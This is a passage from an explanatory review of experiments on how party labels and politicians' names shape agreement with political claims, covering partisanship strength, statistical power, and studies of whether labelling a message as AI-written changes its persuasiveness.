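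Other evidence suggests that most partisan answers are sincere. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study suggesting that partisans really did see the economy differently after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. *Partisan Expressive Responding* (Graham, 2026) reviews two decades of research on expressive responding and concludes that it alone does not appear to explain most partisan gaps, although the way researchers ask a question can noticeably change the gap. The evidence for expressive responding is especially strong on economic conditions, which may be why inflation forecasts moved so much.

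A smaller gap after payment is also hard to interpret. Partisans who don't know the inflation rate may guess in their party's favour without lying, and payment may make them guess more carefully. *Expressive Survey Responding* argues that many partisan beliefs are interchangeable ways of justifying a fixed allegiance, so people may drop one belief for money and still vote the same way. Payment also works only for questions that have a correct answer. Researchers can't pay someone for the right opinion on whether loyalty to friends is good, so this explanation is hard to test for most of the statements in speaker-identity experiments.

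Demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think researchers want, look less worrying. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers expected to find. This did not change the results, and even paying people to answer as the researchers hoped made no consistent difference. Sood (2019), in *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention*, suggested inattention as a reason. Telling participants the hypothesis changed the share who could identify it by between −5 and +25 percentage points, so many probably hadn't taken it in and couldn't act on it. Inattentive participants may also miss the speaker's name, in which case experiments understate how much the name matters to people who notice it.

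### What readers know about the policy

If a name is a shortcut, people should rely on it less when they have facts or when they think harder. Many earlier tests of this had mixed results. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, ran two large experiments with American adults, randomly assigning some to read policy details and others to conditions that demanded more mental effort. The policy details weakened the influence of party cues, but effortful thinking alone did not. Hanel and colleagues had similarly found that telling readers to think carefully made no consistent difference. People who know only which party supports a policy have little else to think about, however hard they try.

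This result fits the shortcut explanation but does not rule out loyalty. According to the NOMIS Foundation, which supports McKay's work, the researchers note that some people may use policy details to form their own opinions, while others may search them for hints about which position suits their group. The effect of information also varied by issue.

In an experiment on American tax policy, summarized in LSE (2019), Democratic participants would back either a sales tax or an income tax, depending on their party's position, until they learned that sales taxes are regressive, meaning that they take a larger share of poorer people's incomes. After that, their party's position influenced them less. Party cues also had less influence on a policy whose ideological direction was obvious than on an ambiguous one.

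Bullock's 2011 experiments, one of which used the news article on Medicaid, varied both the parties' positions and the content of the policy to compare their effects directly. Participants' opinions moved at least as much with the policy information as with the party cues, and the cues did not stop people from thinking about the policy. These results are hard to reconcile with Cohen's first study, in which the terms of a welfare plan made no detectable difference once readers knew the parties' positions, even though both researchers gave readers substantial detail. Cohen's small, strongly partisan sample may explain part of the difference.

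Skytte (2025) found in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* that party cues in real news coverage barely changed most people's policy views. This may be partly because news reports usually contain some facts about a policy, and many readers already know where the parties stand.

### Arguments and leaders add up

A strong version of the loyalty explanation holds that a leader's position stops supporters from being persuaded by arguments against it. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested this on 24 policy issues with 48 persuasive messages. In September 2021 they surveyed more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Trump or Biden in 2020. Each person gave an opinion on five issues, and before each answer saw their leader's position, a message with arguments and evidence against that position,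 both, or neither.

In MIT's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, Rand and Tappin give the example of whether the military should be allowed to waterboard suspected terrorists. Some Trump voters read a paragraph citing a 2014 Senate report that such techniques rarely yield reliable intelligence. The researchers expected the paragraph to persuade people less if they had just learned that Trump endorsed waterboarding, but it changed opinions by a similar amount either way. The same was true across issues and demographic groups. Learning the leader's position also changed opinions, often more than the arguments did. Brailey and Kelly (2024) independently reran the analysis in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and confirmed the results.

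Bayes' rule implies this when a name and an argument are separate pieces of evidence. If Anna and Ben read an argument for the bus lane that is twice as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false, the odds double for both of them. Anna goes from 80% to 89% and Ben from 40% to 57%. The argument persuades Ben too, although he still distrusts the mayor and ends up less convinced than Anna.

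The experiment rules out the idea that loyalty to these leaders stops people from responding to arguments. It does not prove that people treat the leader's position as evidence, even though the effects of the position and the argument add up. Loyalty unconnected to the policy's merits could also add to an argument's effect without weakening it. The experiment also presented the leaders' positions without the justifications that partisan media would normally supply, and those justifications might have weakened the opposing arguments.

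*Endorsements vs. information* (2025) reports experiments on COVID-19 vaccination that show the same difference between names and arguments. In October 2020, Trump's endorsement of a vaccine raised support among Republicans and lowered it among Democrats. Information about how well vaccines and boosters worked raised people's intention to get one by similar amounts across the political spectrum, from strong Republicans to strong Democrats. To the researchers' surprise, by April 2021 endorsements by Obama and Biden discouraged unvaccinated Democrats as well as unvaccinated Republicans. The researchers suggest that Democrats who were still unvaccinated by then may have had weak ties to the party, or may have taken any endorsement as a bad sign about the vaccine.

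*Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reviews such work and concludes that it does not justify claims of pervasive or inevitable partisan motivated reasoning. As the title indicates, however, evidence changed minds less in hostile contexts.

### Issues that people care about

Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking*, found that whether people follow their party less on issues that matter to them depends on the direction in which the party tries to move them. People may have more reason to hold a view of their own on such issues. In the autumn of 2018, Barber and Pope asked 978 Americans to rate how much they cared about each of 20 issues on a five-point scale. Some weeks later, just after the midterm elections, they asked the same people for their positions on those issues. Each question mentioned, at random, a liberal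 position of Trump's, a conservative one or none. Trump had at some time taken both sides on every issue, so either position was plausible.

The researchers scored support for the liberal position as 1, opposition as −1 and "don't know" as 0. Hearing that Trump took the liberal side moved answers 0.32 in the liberal direction among Republicans who did not care about an issue at all, and 0.22 among those who cared very much. When Trump took the conservative side, those who cared very much moved more. Their answers shifted 0.18 in the conservative direction, compared with 0.06 among those who didn't care, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

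Republicans who cared about an issue were harder to move away from their party's usual position and easier to move towards it. If people followed a leader only when they lacked an opinion, caring about an issue would not make them easier to move towards the party's position. Barber and Pope suggest that this effect reflects people's willingness to accept what fits their existing beliefs. Even so, Republicans who cared very much still moved further towards Trump's liberal positions than towards his conservative ones. Trump was the only leader in the experiment, which had no comparable test for Democrats. People also rated for themselves how important each issue was, and those with more political knowledge and stronger partisanship tended to give higher ratings. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for both, but some other difference between people who care and people who don't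 could still explain it.

### Suspected motives

Robison tested whether partisans follow their party out of loyalty or use its position as a shortcut for judging a policy. American partisans read arguments for and against a policy. One version mentioned no party. In another, the reader's own party supported the policy and the other party opposed it. A third version added a short passage suggesting that lobbyists or campaign donors had shaped the party's position.

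If loyalty drives the effect, supporters should dismiss the hint and follow the party anyway. If they use the party as a shortcut, the hint should weaken the party's influence, but less so when the policy is typical of the party or the lobbyists are its natural allies. Robison also suggests that people may be "wary cooperators" who dislike being taken advantage of and so resist a leader who seems to act out of self-interest, regardless of how much the policy would benefit them.

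Three experiments, with 1,013, 1,582 and 2,460 partisans, covered the privatization of air traffic control and changes to state taxes. The party's backing raised support by about 8 percentage points, and the hint of lobbying cut this increase roughly in half. The cut was about as large when the policy was typical of the party as when it wasn't. Compared with the party's backing alone, lobbying by companies reduced Republicans' support by 12 points, and lobbying by labour unions reduced it by 8. This doesn't fit the shortcut explanation, because Republicans tend to trust companies more than Democrats do. Readers who saw the hint expected the policy's results to be nearly as good as readers who saw only the party's backing did. They seem to have objected more to how the party reached its position than to the policy itself.

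These results count against pure loyalty and favour the wary-cooperator account over the simple shortcut. The evidence weakened when Robison repeated the tax experiment in September 2020 with 1,027 people. Party backing raised support by 12 points without the hint and 10 points with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Combining all four experiments still gave estimates of 8 points without the hint and 4 with it. While Robison varied the situation, Bakker, Lelkes and Malka, whom the next section covers, compared people with different levels of political sophistication and party identity.

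### When labels made almost no difference

In *A political spectrograph*, Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2025) found that party labels had almost no effect on agreement. The study mainly examined how Americans understand the scale from liberal to conservative. In May 2024 they recruited 508 people through the survey platform Prolific, chosen to match the American population on age, gender, race or ethnicity, and party.

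The researchers wrote 68 opinion statements (30 liberal, 30 conservative and 8 centrist) in the style of a politically minded person talking online or face to face. Each participant rated a random 30 of them. A randomly chosen group saw the statements alone, and the rest saw each one after a prefix such as "A Democrat says". The prefix always matched the statement's slant, attributing liberal statements to Democrats, conservative ones to Republicans and centrist ones to independents. Participants used sliders from −50 to 50 to rate each statement's political position, how much they agreed with it and how they felt about it.

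For nearly every kind of reader and statement, the ratings were about the same with and without labels. Democrats agreed more with the liberal statements and Republicans with the conservative ones, whether or not the statements were labelled. The only statistically significant difference in average ratings was that strong Republicans disagreed more with liberal statements that carried the Democratic label (p = 0.03). That could easily be chance, because there were 30 comparisons (five groups of readers, three kinds of statement and two ratings, placement and agreement), and at the usual threshold one or two would be expected to come out significant even if labels had no effect.

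An earlier pilot study did not show the difference either. Its 296 participants, who leaned liberal, were 166 workers from Mechanical Turk (Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks), 90 students at a Midwestern university and 40 volunteers. Several small differences ran the opposite way, with slightly more neutral answers under a label, but none was significant. The researchers speculate that Prolific's participants are more "naïve" than Mechanical Turk's, and so more easily swayed by a label.

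The labels may have had little effect here, when names mattered in other experiments, because they always matched the statements and so gave readers little information they couldn't work out for themselves. Participants of all political leanings placed the statements in roughly the same positions on the scale, with or without labels. In terms of Bayes' rule, the label's likelihood ratio was close to 1. In the studies by Hanel and colleagues and by Afrouzi and colleagues, by contrast, the name could add information that wasn't in the words. A label might have been informative for the one statement that confused people, which was sympathetic to the Soviet Union and which each side attributed to the other.

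The speaker was also generic. "A Democrat" could be any of tens of millions of people, with no record to judge and no authority to speak for the party. One unnamed Democrat's opinion is much weaker evidence of where the party stands than what Cohen's and Robison's readers learned, which was that nearly all of a party's legislators backed a plan.

The sample was also modest. If the five groups of readers had been equal in size, each comparison would have had about 50 people who saw labels and 50 who didn't. The margin of error on such a difference is about ±0.4 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a moderate effect within any one group. The researchers say a larger sample might reveal further differences.

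## Do strong partisans react more, and do other groups differ?

In most studies that compare them, strong partisans react more to a speaker's name than weak partisans do. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because few studies had enough participants to test the difference and some analyses assume part of the result. How people feel about the parties may matter more than which party they say they belong to. Studies have found conflicting results for political knowledge and education. Democrats and Republicans in the United States react in broadly similar ways.

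### Trump on both sides of an issue

A Republican who agrees with a Republican leader's call for lower taxes may be following the leader or may simply want lower taxes. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope avoided this problem by using Donald Trump, who had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. These included abortion, immigration, guns, health care, climate change and the minimum wage, according to *Does political party trump ideology?*, a BYU News summary from the university where both researchers worked.

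A control group gave its opinions without hearing about Trump. A second group learned that Trump supported the liberal position on each issue, and a third learned that he supported the conservative one. For example, people in the liberal group read that Trump had said he supported raising the minimum wage above $10 an hour, and then said whether they supported it too. Trump had really taken both positions on each issue.

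People who hold conservative views for their own sake should ignore or even resent being told that Trump takes a liberal position, while people who follow the party should move left when told this and right when told he takes a conservative one. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives, and people with little political knowledge were the most likely to move with him in either direction. Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty motivates opinions more than ideological principle does, and that many self-described conservatives are not as conservative as they claim.

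In their later study of issue importance, Republicans who didn't care about an issue shifted 0.32 towards Trump's liberal positions, equivalent to 16 in every 100 switching from opposing the liberal policy to supporting it.

The result for self-described conservatives is the most striking, but it doesn't prove that they lack principles. If they regard Trump as a reliable conservative, his support for a policy is some evidence that conservatives should like it, even if it sounds liberal. This shortcut explanation, described in the previous section, predicts the same movement as loyalty does. People may also use the word "conservative" to name their side rather than the policies they want.

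The four groups also overlap. Many strong Republicans call themselves conservative and approve of Trump, so three of the four findings may largely reflect the same effect. Democrats in the experiment heard from an opponent, so we can't tell from their answers how far they would follow a leader of their own. Repeating the experiment with a Democratic leader would be hard because, according to BYU News, few party leaders endorse policies that go against their party's dominant ideology.

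### What a straight line assumes

Hanel and colleagues also reported that strong supporters reacted more than weak ones, in both their American and their British study of politicians' names. Their regression for the eight lines by Democratic politicians shows where much of this comes from. Each reader had a political score, negative on the Democratic side and positive on the Republican side. Compared with showing no name, adding the true speaker's name changed agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, by an estimated

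−0.10 − 0.72 × political score

| Reader's political score | Estimated effect of the true name |
|---|---|
| −1 (Democratic side) | +0.62 |
| −0.5 | +0.26 |
| 0 (average) | −0.10 |
| +0.5 | −0.46 |
| +1 (Republican side) | −0.82 |

The researchers don't state the score's unit, but it can be worked out from the standard errors, which give the typical size of the chance error in each estimate. In a regression like this one, with groups of equal size, the standard error of the 0.72 should equal the standard error of the 0.10 divided by the score's standard deviation. Both standard errors are 0.08, so the standard deviation is close to 1. A reader at −1 is therefore about one standard deviation to the Democratic side of the average participant.

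In the table, a reader at −1 reacts more than a reader at −0.5, but the formula makes this almost inevitable. It is a straight line, so the estimated effect has to grow steadily as readers get further from the point where it is zero. Suppose a Democrat's name adds 0.5 points for every reader on the Democratic side and subtracts 0.5 for every reader on the Republican side, however strongly they support their party. If scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, the best-fitting straight line through these effects has a slope of −0.375. It gives an effect of +0.19 for a reader at −0.5 and +0.75 for a reader at −2, although the true effect is +0.5 for both.

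Hanel and colleagues also split each party's supporters into weaker and stronger halves and plotted their ratings. The speaker's name made a bigger difference among the stronger supporters. But these plots illustrate the regression result using the same people and the same score, and the researchers did not separately test whether strong Democrats differed from weak ones. To do that, they would need to measure strength separately, for example as distance from the midpoint of the seven-point party scale, and check whether the name's effect changed with it within each party.

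The score has two other weaknesses as a measure of partisanship. First, it partly measures liking for Clinton and Trump, and half of the Democratic quotations were Clinton's, so strong Democrats in this study are partly defined as people who like the speaker. Second, participants answered the questions behind the score after rating the quotations, so the names they had just seen could have influenced their answers. The researchers had recruited people who already identified as liberals or conservatives, which limits this second problem.

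### Trust and strong attitudes

The British study, which attributed bland statements to Theresa May or Jeremy Corbyn, included questions meant to find out why strong supporters might react more. They covered how much people trusted their own party's politicians, whether they feared criticism from fellow supporters for disagreeing, whether disagreeing with the party made them uncomfortable, and how strongly they felt about British politics.

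None of these traits clearly changed the effect of the names. Only one of eight tests was statistically significant, for discomfort about disagreeing, in the second set of statements (p = .03). The same test was not significant in the first set (p = .71). Hanel and colleagues attribute the significant result to chance, and they are probably right. If none of these traits mattered, eight independent tests would still have a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of producing at least one result below the usual threshold of .05. A common correction divides that threshold by the number of tests, giving .05 / 8 = .006, which the result does not meet.

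The wording of the questions may explain why strong support for a party matters when trust in its politicians and strong political attitudes do not. The questions about attitude strength covered British politics in general, and a person can care a great deal about politics while disliking every party. The questions about trust asked about the party's politicians "on average". Labour's members of parliament had passed a vote of no confidence in Corbyn in 2016, so some Labour supporters may have trusted him but not the party's other politicians, or the reverse.

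In the first study, atheists completed a 14-item questionnaire on how strongly they identified as atheists, with subscales for things like solidarity and how central atheism was to their self-image. None of the 12 tests showed that strong identifiers reacted more to a Bible or Tanakh label. But the study had only 162 participants across five conditions, so it could easily have missed a real difference between groups.

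### Why a difference in reactions is hard to detect

Suppose *N* people take part in an experiment, half of them see a speaker's name, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the name's average effect is

√(σ² / (N/2) + σ² / (N/2)) = 2σ / √N

Suppose a study splits its participants into two equal groups, strong and weak partisans, and estimates the effect in each. Each group has half as many people, so each estimate has a standard error √2 times that of the average effect. Subtracting one estimate from the other combines their errors, which multiplies the standard error by √2 again. The difference between the groups therefore has a standard error of 4σ / √N, twice that of the average effect.

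To detect a difference between groups that is as large as the average effect, a study needs four times as many people as it needs to detect the average effect itself, because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample. Differences between strong and weak partisans are usually smaller than the average effect. If the difference is half as large, the study needs 4 × 4 = 16 times as many people. The table shows how many people a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect or the difference, when the average effect is 0.2 standard deviations.

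| What the study is trying to detect | Size in standard deviations | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| The average effect of the name | 0.20 | about 780 |
| A difference between two groups, as large as the average effect | 0.20 | about 3,140 |
| A difference between two groups, half as large | 0.10 | about 12,500 |

The standard error of the difference in effect between strong partisans and everyone else is twice that of the average effect when the two groups are the same size. It is 2.1 times as large when strong partisans are a third of the sample and 3.3 times as large when they are a tenth.

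This is why it is easy to show that Democrats and Republicans react differently to a Democrat's name, but hard to show that strong and weak Democrats do. In the regression above, the reactions of readers at −1 and +1 differ by 1.44 points, because they move in opposite directions. The reactions of readers at −1 and −0.5 differ by only 0.36 points, a quarter as much. Detecting this smaller difference with the same confidence takes about 16 times as many people, if the groups are otherwise comparable.

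Checking whether the effect in each group is statistically significant is a common but misleading substitute for testing the difference between the groups. Suppose a speaker's name raises agreement by 0.30 points among strong partisans and 0.15 among weak ones, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.10. The effect among strong partisans is three standard errors from zero, which is statistically significant, while the effect among weak partisans is one and a half, which is not. But the difference between the two effects is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.14, so both groups could react alike.

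Researchers can't assign people to be strong partisans, so even with larger samples, another trait could explain any difference between strong and weak partisans' reactions. They can compare strong and weak Republicans who approve of Trump equally, but only if they measured approval, and the same goes for every other trait that might matter.

### A test with more people

*Affect or Ideology?* (Fuller, de la Cerda and Rametta, 2023) had a sample large enough to look more closely at strength of partisanship. In autumn 2022, the researchers showed 3,098 American adults three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $12 an hour, a 20% increase in the border protection budget, and higher subsidies for farmers. For each proposal, participants read that it came from a Republican, Democratic or non-partisan group. The researchers asked about party first and then randomized separately among Democrats,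 Republicans and independents, so that each group was spread almost evenly across the versions. This makes the comparisons more precise, but the researchers still did not assign party itself.

In a simple comparison, both parties' supporters followed the familiar pattern: they responded to backing from their own side and from the other side, and strong partisans responded more. Backing from the other side tended to have a bigger effect than backing from their own. Independents who leaned towards neither party didn't detectably react to backing from either side.

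The researchers then used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that looks for subgroups by repeatedly splitting the sample where the treatment's effect seems to differ most. It uses separate parts of the data to choose the splits and to estimate the effects, which makes it less likely to mistake noise for a subgroup. With this stricter method, people's reactions to the other party's backing still varied, but their reactions to their own party's backing didn't detectably vary, except among Republicans on the border budget.

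The gap between a person's feelings towards the two parties best predicted their reaction to the other party. People with a large gap turned against a proposal more when the other party backed it. Ideology, interest in politics and political knowledge added little. This suggests that when strong partisans do react more, it may be mostly because they dislike the other side more, not because they defer more to their own.

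That conclusion is tentative. By the arithmetic above, a sample of 3,098 people can detect only differences about as large as a typical average effect, or somewhat smaller ones because each person gave three ratings. The study could therefore miss a modest difference in how strong and weak partisans react to their own party's backing.

### Liking a party and belonging to it

Guntermann (2019), in *Experiments on Party Cue Effects*, an early draft, goes further and argues that people's reactions depend on how much they like a party, not whether they identify with it. In America, identifying with one party usually goes with disliking the other, but countries with several parties are different. Guntermann used the 2015 Canadian Election Study, in which voters rated the parties from 0 to 100, to see how each party's supporters felt about the rest. The table gives the percentage who rated another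 party at 50 or above.

| Supporters of | Conservatives | Liberals | New Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | – | 44% | 37% |
| Liberals | 40% | – | 72% |
| New Democrats | 23% | 71% | – |

In Canada, 9% of Liberal supporters, 18% of supporters of the left-wing New Democrats and 35% of Conservative supporters rated their own party favourably and both other parties unfavourably. Researchers who sort Canadians by party and assume they dislike all the other parties would therefore misdescribe most of them.

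Guntermann then reanalyzed a 2004 experiment by Merolla, Stephenson and Zechmeister with 196 Canadian students. Some students learned which party supported a proposal, and others didn't. When the New Democrats backed a special status for seasonal workers in unemployment insurance, support rose among the party's own supporters and among students who didn't identify with the party but rated it above the midpoint. Liberal backing for an ombudsman for older people raised support among non-Liberals who liked the Liberals. On same-sex marriage, Liberal backing raised support only among Liberals who rated their party at 90 or above, and lowered support among Liberals who rated it at 60 or below.

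Guntermann concludes that identifying with a party is neither necessary nor sufficient for following it, but the results are mixed. Two of the six cues had no detectable effect. Conservatives who liked their party a lot moved away from its position in one case, and Liberals who liked theirs a lot did the same in another. Each regression estimated 22 coefficients from fewer than 200 students, and only 4% of the Liberals, a handful of people, had rated their party at 90 or above. With so little data, some odd patterns will appear by chance.

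The argument is more persuasive than this experiment because it has support from other studies. In Guntermann's earlier study of Spain, people without a party followed a party's position if they preferred that party to one on the opposite side of the issue. Fuller and colleagues' American results are consistent with this, and they come from a much larger sample and a method designed to avoid false discoveries. The argument would also explain why Hanel and colleagues found larger effects with a score that included feelings about Clinton and Trump, but not with questions about politics in general. However, feelings about parties, like party membership, are not randomly assigned, so none of these studies shows that liking a party causes people to follow it.

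### When strong partisans stand out

Larger effects among strong partisans seem to appear most clearly under four conditions, although none of these experiments varied all four.

Strong partisans react more when people have strong feelings about the speaker. Attributing statements to Trump, Clinton or Corbyn divided their strong supporters from their strong opponents. May's name lowered average agreement in one of the two sets of statements, but it did not detectably widen the gap between the two sides. Sabin-Miller and colleagues attributed statements to an unnamed Democrat or Republican and found almost no effect even among strong partisans. A famous name isn't essential, though, since Fuller and colleagues found that strong partisans also reacted more to party groups. The topic also has to concern the group. Hanel and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Wyer in which American partisans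 found arguments about euthanasia more persuasive when they came from their own party, but the party made little or no difference to arguments about university credit requirements.

To change agreement, the speaker's name also has to add information that people couldn't infer from the claim itself. Trump's support for a higher minimum wage was news to many Republicans, and strong Republicans had the most reason to care about it. A name that confirms what the claim already suggests adds less information for strong partisans, who probably recognize their own side's slogans fastest.

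Finally, strong partisans' ratings must have room to change. Suppose a leader's name would raise everyone's rating of a policy by one point on a 7-point scale. A lukewarm supporter who rates the policy 5 goes up to 6, but a devoted supporter who already rates it 6.6 can rise by only 0.4, so devoted supporters will appear to react less. Hanel and colleagues avoided this by choosing quotations that didn't obviously belong to a party. Without names, readers one unit to either side of the average differed by only 0.3 to 0.4 points. Trump's liberal positions also left Republicans room to move, because many of them started on the conservative side.

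Outside these conditions the pattern is less reliable. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not find that strong partisans reacted more to a warning about ChatGPT's bias. A later section covers their work on distrust of the chatbot.

### Political knowledge and education

Some theories predict that people who know little about politics rely most on the speaker's name, because they have little else to go on. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, people with little political knowledge were indeed among those most likely to follow Trump. But *Understanding partisan cue receptivity* (Bakker, Lelkes and Malka, 2020) found in a series of survey experiments that people with low cognitive resources, meaning less ability or inclination to think hard about politics, did not follow party cues more than others.

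Bakker and colleagues also tested the opposite prediction, that people follow their party most when they identify strongly with it and have the mental resources to work out what its position requires of them. This should happen if people follow their party to express who they are. The evidence was mixed, and its strength varied with the study, the measure of cognitive resources, and the versions of the question being compared. Bakker and colleagues conclude that people who follow a party are more often using their abilities to express an identity than making up for a lack of ability.

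Other work offers some support for this view. Guntermann cites research in which people took longer to answer policy questions when they saw party cues, although a shortcut should save time. He also cites a study by Slothuus in which people who knew more about politics reacted more strongly to cues.

The disagreement may arise partly because "knowledge" covers several things. Knowing what a policy would do gives people something other than the party to judge by, which fits Tappin and McKay's finding that policy details weaken party cues. Knowing about the parties can strengthen the cues, because a politician's name means little to someone who doesn't know what the politician stands for. But people who follow politics closely may already know the politician's position, in which case reading it again changes nothing.

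These influences could make people in the middle react most. Suppose a reader reacts only if they know who the politician is and did not already know the politician's position:

| Political knowledge | Know who the politician is | Don't already know the position | React to the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Medium | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| High | 95% | 20% | 19% |

These percentages are invented, and the table assumes that the two kinds of knowledge are unrelated within each row. A straight line fitted to the last column would decline slightly with knowledge and miss the peak in the middle. If the politician were a little-known senator instead of a president, the best-informed people would react most. Studies that used different politicians and measures could therefore get different results without any of them being wrong.

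The evidence on education is weaker still. In Hanel and colleagues' study of atheists, agreement among less educated participants was 4.86 out of 7 for the unlabelled verses, but 4.03 with the Bible label and 4.31 with the Tanakh label. Among more educated participants it was 4.38, 4.23 and 4.61, with no clear effect of either label. The effect of each label differed significantly by education (p = .007 and p = .002). However, both tests use the same control group of about 32 people, perhaps half of them less educated. If those 16 or so people happened to like the verses unusually well, both labels would seem to lower agreement among the less educated.

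Education made no difference in the American study of politicians' quotations, which had 623 participants. The researchers suggest that the approaching 2016 election divided people more sharply than religion had in 2014, the year of their study of atheists. They also mention work by Dan Kahan and colleagues, in which people with better numerical skills judged the results of a skin-rash treatment more accurately but were more polarized about gun control. That research concerns how people interpret evidence, not how they respond to a name, but it is a reason not to assume that education protects people from partisan judgement.

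### Democrats, Republicans and other countries

Supporters of both American parties respond to the name attached to a claim, as Trump's and Biden's voters did in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. Fuller and colleagues found that the effect of the name was larger among stronger partisans in both parties.

The estimates from the study of politicians' quotations seem at first to show a difference. The table gives the effect of each kind of name compared with no name, for readers one unit from the average. Each range covers quotations by Democrats and by Republicans.

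| Reader | Democrat's name | Republican's name |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic side | +0.62 to +0.83 | −0.51 to −0.60 |
| Republican side | −0.82 to −0.89 | +0.19 to +0.26 |

Democratic and Republican names divided readers about equally. Democrats appear loyal to their own side and Republicans mainly hostile to the other, but most of this difference comes from the control group, where readers on the Republican side already agreed more with every kind of statement. Hanel and colleagues conclude that both sides are biased, consistent with a 2017 review by Ditto and colleagues that found similar bias among liberals and conservatives.

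Party cues seem to have smaller effects outside the United States. Guntermann reports that experiments in Canada, Denmark, Mexico and Spain have generally found weaker effects than American ones. In America, almost any cue from one party is also a cue about the other. The other four countries have several competing parties, so an endorsement from one makes it less clear who is on the other side, and people may like two or three parties at once.

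Hanel and colleagues' British results fit this, since names divided Labour and Conservative supporters much less than Democrats and Republicans. The comparison is loose, though, because the studies differed in more than country. The American study used real quotations in the week before a presidential election and recruited people who called themselves liberal or conservative. The British one used statements about personal values that no politician had made and included people with weaker party ties.

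## Does saying that AI wrote a political message change how it is received?

Experiments have not found that an AI label makes a political message less persuasive, though the label sometimes makes readers think the message is slightly less accurate. AI is much less persuasive when people learn that it has instructions to change their minds. People disapprove of campaigns that use AI to contact voters, even though AI messages persuade them.

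### An AI expert, a human expert or no author

Gallegos and colleagues had reasons to expect that an AI label could make a message either less or more persuasive. In earlier studies, people generally preferred human-written news, health messages and social media posts to AI-written ones. But the label might also suggest expertise.

In July 2024 they tested both possibilities with their four GPT-4o messages, each about 100 words long. The messages argued that:

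- geoengineering, or large-scale intervention in the climate, is too risky to consider
- importing drugs endangers safety controls and the American drug industry
- colleges should pay athletes salaries
- social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts

Each message cited two expert sources and quoted an expert, and the researchers corrected factual errors by hand. They chose issues that do not sharply divide the public, because people with weak opinions are easier to persuade and a label can reduce persuasion only if the message persuades someone.

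Participants in the AI-label group read that they would receive "information generated by an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy". The human-label group read that theirs came from a policy expert with the same training, and the third group read only that they would receive information. Participants also picked a number from 1 to 10, supposedly to choose which model, expert or message they would read, but everyone with the same issue got the same text. The label then appeared again with the number they had picked, which probably made it hard to miss. Gallegos and colleagues found that almost everyone in the AI-label group believed their label, as did 89.3% of the human-label group.

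The table shows each group's average results, all on scales from 0 to 100.

| Label | Rise in support for the policy | Perceived accuracy | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 | 63.5 | 43.9 |
| Human policy expert | 10.73 | 64.8 | 45.7 |
| None | 9.35 | 63.9 | 45.6 |

None of the differences between groups is statistically significant. When Gallegos and colleagues controlled for the issue and for people's starting opinions, the AI-labelled messages were 0.11 points more persuasive than the unlabelled ones, with a margin of error from −1.73 to 1.96. The AI label therefore probably reduced the message's effect by at most 1.7 points, or less than a fifth. The researchers consider the comparison with unlabelled messages the most relevant to labelling laws, because those laws would usually leave human-written text unlabelled.

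The comparison with the human expert is less clear. The AI-labelled messages were 1.04 points less persuasive, but the loss could be as large as 2.9 points within the margin of error. When the researchers left out people who disbelieved their label (57 in the human-label group and 29 in the AI-label group), the gap grew to 1.82 points (p = .063). People who doubt the information in a survey may also be harder to persuade, so removing more of them from one group could create a gap by itself.

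Both labels also contained the word "expert", so the study can't show how readers would react to a plain or sceptical AI label, or whether "expert" adds more to a human's credibility than to a machine's.

### Which readers reacted to the label?

Gallegos and colleagues checked whether the label's effect depended on party, knowledge of the issue, experience with AI tools, education or age. The table shows how many points the AI label added to or subtracted from the message's effect in each subgroup.

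| Readers | Compared with the human label | Compared with no label |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −2.85 | −1.16 |
| Republicans | +2.52 | +4.70 |
| Independents | −0.98 | −0.43 |
| Little knowledge of the issue | −0.48 | +0.53 |
| Moderate knowledge | −2.67 | −0.96 |
| High knowledge | −3.16 | −2.29 |
| Less experience with AI | −1.61 | −0.20 |
| More experience with AI | −0.40 | +0.44 |
| No bachelor's degree | +0.56 | +0.96 |
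| Bachelor's degree or more | −2.00 | −0.71 |
| Younger half | +1.14 | +1.70 |
| Older half | −3.13 | −1.36 |

Only the difference between the AI and human labels among older readers remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (b = −3.13, adjusted p = .044). The correction covered only the two age groups, and applying the same method to all twelve subgroups in that column would raise the adjusted p-value to about .23. The gap between the AI and human labels grew by an estimated 0.14 points with each year of age, but this trend narrowly missed significance (p = .073).

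The gap among older readers may be due more to the human expert label than to the AI label. The AI label made the message only 1.36 points less persuasive to them than no label, a difference that could easily be chance. The other 1.77 points of the gap arose because older readers were persuaded more when they thought a human expert had written the message.

Republicans seemed to respond better to the AI label than Democrats did, but the study was too small to establish a difference. The researchers' test for party differences used a small baseline group, the roughly 6% of participants who were not Democrats, Republicans or independents, so its estimates are very uncertain. Comparing the two parties directly from the published estimates, the effect of the AI label relative to no label was 5.9 points more favorable among Republicans than among Democrats, with a standard error of about 2.7 and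 a p-value of about .03 before any correction. With so many possible comparisons, this is a reason to run a larger study rather than a finding. The sample also included only about 320 Republicans, and the study can't separate strong partisans from weak ones.

### Less accurate but no less persuasive

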